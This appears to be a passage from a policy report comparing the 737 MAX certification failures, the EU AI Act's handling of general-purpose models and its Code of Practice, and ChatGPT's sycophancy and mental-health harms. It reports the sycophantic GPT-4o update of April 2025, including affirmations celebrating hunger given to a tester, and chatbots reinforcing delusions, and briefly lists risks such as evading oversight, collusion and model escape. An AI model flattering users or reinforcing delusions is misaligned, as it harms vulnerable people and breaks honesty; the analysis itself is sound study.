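Defenders of delegation point out that a regulator cannot match the manufacturer's expertise. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also accepts delegation in principle. Most aviation authorities use it, and the reviewers thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. Flying also became much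 safer during the decades when regulators were delegating work to manufacturers.

This is a good argument for letting Boeing's engineers do most of the calculations, but a weaker one for letting Boeing decide what the FAA needed to know. Without 1,500 colleagues, an official could still have asked what would happen if one sensor failed, but would have needed to know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that its limit had risen to 2.5 degrees, and that a test pilot had failed to stop it in time. The reviewers noted that other authorities publish criteria for what a manufacturer must show them, such as how new and how critical a system is, but they could not tell how Boeing and the FAA decided what Boeing had to show.

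The reviewers believe more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But ending delegation alone would not have solved the problem, because FAA engineers would still have relied on Boeing's description of its own product. Governments that rely on AI developers to assess their own models depend on those developers in the same way.

### The estimate between the two crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. The order did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later and began work on new software. That month an American captain complained through a confidential reporting system that pilots were flying the MAX without adequate training or information.

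On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, even with the new instructions, leaving the software uncorrected would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA still let the MAX fly because it regarded the instructions as an adequate safeguard until the new software was ready, which it expected by July 2019.

A rough calculation shows why the delay may have looked acceptable. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years) is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. An average of 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a 2% chance of a crash. That is much less alarming than 15 crashes, though whether it is acceptable is debatable.

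However, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Investigators already knew of two flights, both by the same Lion Air aircraft, on which a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. On the first, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew by telling them to cut the power to the stabiliser. On the second, the next day, the aircraft crashed. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such events would be only 2%. The FAA could have argued that it would not hear about sensor failures that crews handled easily, and that the new instructions would help. But if a quarter of crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from about 0.02 to 0.5.

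The instructions were not enough for the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. They cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

HSToday reports that a later review by the inspector general found the FAA's response broadly in line with its process for assessing risk after an accident. The FAA knew about the harm and had estimated it, but still relied on the assumption about pilots that had misled Boeing.

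### The reforms and the door plug

In its return-to-service review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training, and it allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding.

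The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must review assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates work on important new features. The act also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees represent the agency and makes it illegal to interfere with their work.

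These measures address the right problem, but behaviour has been harder to change. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported that Boeing had made retaliation against the FAA's representatives less likely but had not ruled it out. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open, including one to update the rule that determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards.

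On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, killing nobody. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair at the factory and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so later inspectors had no reason to check the bolts. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated lapses in the same procedure.

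The accident shows how narrow the certification reforms were. Congress had concentrated on what designers must tell the FAA, but this time the missing information was in the factory. The accident does not show that the reforms failed, because the door plug's design was sound and the fault arose in manufacturing. The FAA at least grounded the aircraft more quickly, acting the next day without waiting for a second accident.

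Pressure on the FAA's representatives also continued. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative believed did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. That same month the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019.

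## The EU AI Act and the models it first left out

Product safety law is mostly about whether products such as aircraft, medicines and refrigerants are safe for their known uses. The European Commission, which drafts laws for the European Union (EU), based its first AI law on the same principle. But the Commission's April 2021 draft did not cover AI models that have no particular use until a customer finds one. Although researchers pointed this out within four months, the EU could not enforce any rules for such models until August 2026.

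### Classification by intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sorted AI by the risks of its uses. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed uses that posed a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights if the system met requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, and passed an assessment before sale. These duties fell mainly on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The proposal imposed few or no duties for other systems.

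A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check, such as a medical device, or if its use appeared in Annex III. This list covered eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and included software for screening job applications. The Commission limited the list to systems whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear soon. The Commission could add uses later, but only within the eight areas.

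Classification therefore depended on a system's intended purpose, an approach that Boine and Rolnick (2023) criticised in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. Software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs has an intended purpose, as does software that looks for potholes, to use two examples from *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. A large language model can screen job applications, answer medical questions or write birthday poems. If its developer offers it for no particular use, nobody can tell from the list whether it is high-risk.

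The Commission had considered imposing requirements on all AI systems whatever their risk, which would have covered such models. It chose to regulate only high-risk uses, mainly to keep compliance costs down.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, almost a year before the proposal. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, used it as an example in their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They wrote that if another company adapted GPT-3 for decisions in law or healthcare, it was unclear whether that company or OpenAI had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with general-purpose systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also objected to the closed list of eight areas, because digital assistants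 that gave people financial, legal or medical advice did not seem to belong to any of them.

The governments of the member states discussed the draft in the Council of the European Union that autumn. The Council's compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), addressed the problem in a new article. Under this article, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, so selling one should not trigger any of the requirements. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use would become the provider and take on the duties.

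There is a reasonable argument for this rule, since a hospital software company knows that its product will advise doctors, while the developer of the underlying model may not. But the software company usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that several hundred applications could depend on a single general-purpose system, so one flaw could affect them all. Suppose 300 companies build on the same model and each spends €100,000 testing it for the same bias (both figures are invented). Together they would spend €30 million looking for a fault that only the developer can remove at its source. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that the drafts could shift responsibility from some of the world's biggest companies to small firms.

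Some of the harms were also known. The institute's paper of May 2022 cites research showing that language models had produced extremist content, expressed bias against Muslims and revealed personal data. It also mentions a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person, in fact a tester posing as a patient, to commit suicide. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter of 25 October 2022 in which ten civil society organisations called for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later, on 30 November.

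### From ignorance to a decision

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. It probably did, since few people expected a chatbot to attract an estimated 100 million users in about two months. But the gap in the draft existed regardless of how many people used such models.

A specialist in language models could have seen the problem by reading the draft, without new research, and several did, so this was not societal ignorance. In April 2021 the gap may have been institutional ignorance, if the Commission's drafters had not understood what GPT-3 meant for their classification. Some caution is needed when judging this in hindsight, because the Commission had received 1,215 contributions to an earlier consultation on AI, and some comments in any set that large will later look prescient.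 The Council's text is stronger evidence, because it shows that by November 2021 the information had reached lawmakers and they had responded by writing an exemption. After that, the omission was a decision that better communication could not have fixed.

EU legislators were already reconsidering the decision to leave out general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared, and its release strengthened the change. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, using a text that member states' ambassadors had approved in November. The text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes.

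### The final law and the compute threshold

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of these models. More than 50 organisations and individuals supported the AI Now Institute's brief on the subject, *GPAI is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. France, Germany and Italy preferred to let developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise became a new chapter of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

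The chapter covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

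The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a language model, a good approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, the model named in the early warnings, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. It would not be presumed to carry systemic risk, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold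 as carrying such risk, for example because they have many users.

The threshold selects models for scrutiny without naming a harm, much as the European Environment Agency's editors suggested closer scrutiny of chemicals that persist and spread. But it measures computing power, which is only a rough guide to capability. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, while cheaper computing lets more ordinary models cross it. In 2024, training a model that met the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A year later, experts advising the Commission warned that there could be hundreds of such models within a few years.

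The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. In July 2026, its consolidated text of *Article 51* still gave 10²⁵. The Commission's power over the list of high-risk uses is narrower. It can add uses within the eight areas, as in the 2021 draft, but only Parliament and the Council can add a ninth area or a new ban, by amending the Act.

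### How the Code of Practice looks for other risks

The Act does not explain in detail how a provider should identify systemic risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that does, written by independent experts after several rounds of comments. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories must always assess four risks:

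- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or with causing such accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Providers must also search for other risks. They begin with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then list specific risks that their models might pose, drawing on examples in the code that range from major accidents to public mental health and the concentration of power. They must consider research and forecasts, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence from the use of similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code suggests interviewing lay people as well as experts, which might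 bring in the kind of knowledge that the Cumbrian sheep farmers had.

Next, the provider examines where each risk could come from. The code lists 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 tendencies, such as colluding with other AI models. It also lists 13 other factors, including the number of users. Finally, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic.

This last step can exclude many of the risks the search has found. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. If a chatbot harms millions of people, but an older, weaker model would have harmed them in the same way, the provider can argue that the risk is not systemic.

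The code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, though it places this testing within the analysis of risks that the provider has already identified. A tester studying cyberattacks may happen to find a different problem, but the code does not clearly require anyone to test a model without a particular risk in mind.

### Who judges the search

The provider makes most of the judgements about risk. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them with a safety margin and decides whether to release the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the provider must repeat the process until all the identified risks are acceptable. This means that a risk the provider has not identified cannot delay the release.

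The provider must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, although it can sometimes send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must explain how the provider searched for risks and why it accepts those that remain. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Boeing gave the FAA much less information about the flight software on the 737 MAX. But the FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, whereas a provider can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the office may not see the report until the day of release.

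The code also requires independent evaluators to test the model. According to the online encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can avoid this if its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, the evaluators' task does not include checking whether the provider's list of risks is complete.

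The AI Office could do that itself, but the experts who led drafting of the chapter doubted it had enough people. They praised its staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit, and 100 staff for the AI safety team.

### Incidents involving systems and models

The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to certain kinds of harm (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Under the Act, however, a model alone is not a system, and becomes part of one when somebody adds other components, such as a chat window. The definition suits high-risk systems, whose providers report incidents to national authorities. Lawmakers then used the same term when they required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. If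 a thief copies a model from its developer's computers, no system has necessarily malfunctioned and nobody has yet come to harm, so it is doubtful that the Act requires a report.

The final definition also leaves out incidents that might have led to harm, which the 2021 proposal included. Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of one such near miss, which another airline had not heard about.

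The code of practice repairs part of this by setting deadlines for a first report whenever a model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Event | Named in the Act's definition? | Deadline under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | No | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | Yes, but without mentioning mental health | 15 days (physical or mental) |
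| Breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| Near miss | No | None |

After a near miss, a provider may still have to update its report on the model and send the new version to the AI Office. But the code is voluntary, and its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions if the two conflict. A provider that wanted to avoid reporting a theft could argue that the five-day rule goes beyond the law.

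The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on reporting incidents deals with high-risk systems, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they revised one other definition and added two, but did not change this one.

### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, so these powers may not cover some of a developer's own tests.

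Meanwhile, the rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, still do not apply. They were due in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. A system already on the market when the rules take effect can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly, so the postponement will affect some products long after 2028.

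The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Its preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption, but an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude pictures of women in 2019. The Council's 2021 text treated realistic fakes as a form of deception and required people who made them to label them. This addressed the harm to viewers who might be fooled but overlooked the harm to the women depicted, for whom a label does little.

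The new ban partly abandons intended purpose as a criterion. It covers systems meant to produce such images and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider can no longer avoid it by offering an image generator for general use. But elsewhere the regulation relies more on intended purpose than before. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider gives it, although a component also counts as having one if its failure would endanger people or property.

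Another change may help information reach the right office. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. When a developer turns its own model into a chatbot, one authority is usually responsible for both, an arrangement Britain lacked early in the BSE epidemic.

### Fixed lists and open-ended duties

With a fixed list, a company knows before it invests what it must do, and a regulator has a definite rule to enforce. Most respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation preferred a risk-based law to blanket rules for all AI. A duty to search for any systemic risk is harder to enforce. To fine a provider for missing one, the Commission would have to show that a competent search would have found it, and hindsight makes that difficult to judge fairly. Specific rules can also help a law keep up with technology.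 *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* concludes that adding provisions for general-purpose models made the AI Act more future-proof, even though they departed from the principle of treating all technologies alike.

The case against relying on lists starts with the Act's definition of risk. *Article 3* defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. An assessor has to name a harm before estimating either, so the omitted groundwater damage from MTBE would count as zero here too. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes a broader objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), arguing that lawmakers who choose to treat AI's harms as risks also adopt the habits and blind spots of risk regulation in other fields. Risk regulation is poorly suited to injuries that are hard to measure, such as those to dignity, and it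 can distract lawmakers from other tools, such as liability or conditional licences.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and argues that better risk assessment cannot solve the problem, because many harms arise from interactions between models, companies, users and the rules themselves. In Paz's account, companies design products around the legal categories, and harm moves to places that regulators watch less closely. The compute threshold does create an incentive to do this, since a developer could stop training just below 10²⁵ operations. But Paz offers no measured case of harm moving in this way. Paz also recommends simulating a policy's effects before adopting it, though a simulation can reveal only the interactions its designers have allowed for.

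Lists also go out of date. Clarke and colleagues warned the Commission of this, citing arms control, where governments have struggled to update their lists of controlled goods. The AI Act's history supports their warning, since almost five years passed between their submission on general-purpose systems and the day the Commission could first enforce rules for such systems.

An open-ended duty could work faster because it needs no amendment when a new harm appears. But under the code of practice, the company that searches for new risks has reasons not to find any. If a provider identifies a new systemic risk, it must analyse it, set a standard for accepting it, and delay the release if the model doesn't meet that standard, whereas a provider that finds nothing can go ahead. McGarity described much the same incentive among the companies that sold MTBE.

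## Chatbots and psychological harm

A developer that draws up its own list of risks can leave off a harm its staff already know about. OpenAI did this with two risks to ChatGPT users, sycophancy and emotional reliance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, even when they are wrong. Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that damages the user's relationships, wellbeing or daily obligations. Researchers had described both by April 2025, but OpenAI had no release test for either. That month it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it four days later.

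### Early evidence of attachment and flattery

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with such a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people.

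Later researchers could study people who had talked to a chatbot for months, many of them using Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises several of these studies. Some users became both less lonely and more dependent. Others felt intense loss when the company changed the software and their companion behaved differently.

AI developers knew of the problem too. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, warned that people who treat a chatbot as human may rely on it too much. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on its GPT-4o model had a section on emotional reliance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Futurism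 reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted in August 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions.

OpenAI and MIT published two joint studies in March 2025. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Talking to ChatGPT by voice, which the researchers had suspected might matter, made no difference. One researcher told The New York Times (*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*) that the work was like "going into the darkness", because OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

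This finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The month-long study compared ways of using ChatGPT, such as text and voice, but, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, it had no group that didn't use ChatGPT. Still, by early 2025 OpenAI faced uncertainty rather than ignorance, because it knew which harm was possible and roughly how it might happen but lacked a sound estimate of how often it did.

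### The harms OpenAI tracked

On 15 April 2025 the company published a new version of its rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three categories of harm for which it tests its most capable models before release: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join the list, a harm must meet five criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the model to the harm;
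- tests can measure the capability involved;
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- people could not already bring it about with the tools of 2021;
- it is felt immediately, or nobody can put it right.

The first criterion excludes any harm if nobody has worked out how it happens. Before 1974, it would have excluded the effect of CFCs on ozone. Emotional reliance is excluded for other reasons. People were forming attachments to Replika before 2021, and dependence builds up slowly and may be reversible. It might still have passed the severity test, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a grave injury to one user in 250,000 would have affected 2,000 people.

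The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. It also described a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version dropped persuasion on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that persuasion is no longer even a subject for research under the framework.

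The change came nine days before the GPT-4o update but probably did not affect it. OpenAI had meant persuasion to cover models that change people's beliefs, whereas a sycophantic model confirms their existing beliefs and might even have scored low on a test of persuasion. The framework also applied mainly to new frontier models and large jumps in capability, and this was a routine update to an existing model's personality.

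### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is much more informative and less flattering to the company.

In part of a chatbot's training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

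An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight w and the main signal has the rest, the two replies score:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. At a weight of 20%, it scores 0.74 against 0.66 for the other reply, but at 40% it scores 0.68 against 0.72. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see no problem until it passed one third.

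Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Finally, the company gave the update to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of people using the old version, and the users with the update liked it.

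This last test could hardly have revealed the fault, because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up ratings, which had helped cause it. The forecasts of ozone loss had a similar weakness. All the models left out the same reactions, so comparing them could not reveal the omission.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and went ahead. The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day.

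Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

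OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned their work into a release test. This was institutional ignorance within a single company, much like Boeing's with the 737 MAX. Unlike the FAA, however, OpenAI's managers heard from the people who had noticed something wrong, but they gave more weight to numbers that seemed precise than to a vague complaint.

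A delay of a few weeks would have done OpenAI little harm, since nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT, though a company that stopped every update a tester found slightly odd would release very little. OpenAI called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also admitted that it had not focused primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

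### Lawsuits and the first estimates

Families had begun suing chatbot companies before the update. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. The following month, Torney (2025), of the children's media group Common Sense Media, cited press reports of both cases in testimony to the US Senate as evidence that the danger was not theoretical.

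Around the time of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards could fall short. A test that checks a single reply can miss a problem that develops over hundreds of messages.

In October it estimated for the first time how many users showed signs of crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives only percentages. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so they convert as follows:

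| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. They also do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because in any population of 800 million, many people will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and OpenAI did not compare its users with people who do not use chatbots. The estimates also depend on software that recognises rare conversations imperfectly.

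OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad replies, and retrained GPT-5 accordingly. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97% for the retrained version. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it rose from 27% to 92%.

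OpenAI had therefore launched GPT-5 in August without knowing how badly it would do on these conversations. The new scores also need caution, because the company used the same definitions to train the model and to grade it. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies.

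More lawsuits have followed. In December 2025 the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who had killed his mother and himself, sued OpenAI in federal court. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge let the case proceed alongside a separate one on behalf of the mother's estate, which a California court had grouped with a dozen others (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Three more suits came in October 2026, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. In one, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that 23 days before he died he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody warned them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

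OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks the public to reserve judgement until the courts have established the facts. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose internal documents, as litigation over MTBE did, as well as chat logs. But these lawsuits are brought after a death to establish its cause, so even a large number of them cannot show how common the harm is.

### Whether chatbots cause the crises

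Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with individual patients. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot intensively. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her delusions. She was also taking prescription stimulants and sleeping badly, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions went away in hospital, where she was given antipsychotics. Three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics and resumed the stimulants while still using the chatbot heavily, the psychosis returned. The medication changes alone could explain the relapse.

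Østergaard's team at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. They judged that chatbot use had apparently made dozens of patients worse. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the most common problem was worsening delusions, with possible effects on mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The search could find only cases in which a patient had mentioned a chatbot and staff had recorded it, so it probably missed many. The study also had no comparison group, and some people who were already becoming ill may have turned to a chatbot because of their symptoms.

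*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports on two analyses of nearly 400,000 chat messages from 19 people who had suffered delusions. The researchers found that a person might introduce a delusion, but the chatbot kept it going. Some of the logs came from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 such stories. Its founder says that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy, but the sample may not be typical because people choose whether to send in their stories.

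Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the fourth had no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people.

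This is good evidence that sycophancy itself has an effect, because the chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they treated the user's views. But the effect on satisfaction is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. On average, loneliness and relationships did not differ between the groups. This is compatible with the larger trial's result, because with about 90 people in each group, the smaller trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as the larger trial's effect on satisfaction.

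Neither trial was nearly large enough to study psychosis. Suppose three people in 10,000 develop it in a year, and heavy chatbot use raises that rate by half (both figures are assumptions). Researchers would need to follow two groups of about 260,000 people each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They could hardly assign that many people to heavy chatbot use, so evidence on this risk will probably have to come from health records combined with AI companies' data.

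The evidence so far indicates that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are already vulnerable, but it does not settle whether they cause psychosis in people who are not. Hamilton Morrin, who reviewed the evidence for *The Lancet Psychiatry*, is quoted expressing much the same view in BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the evidence on mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

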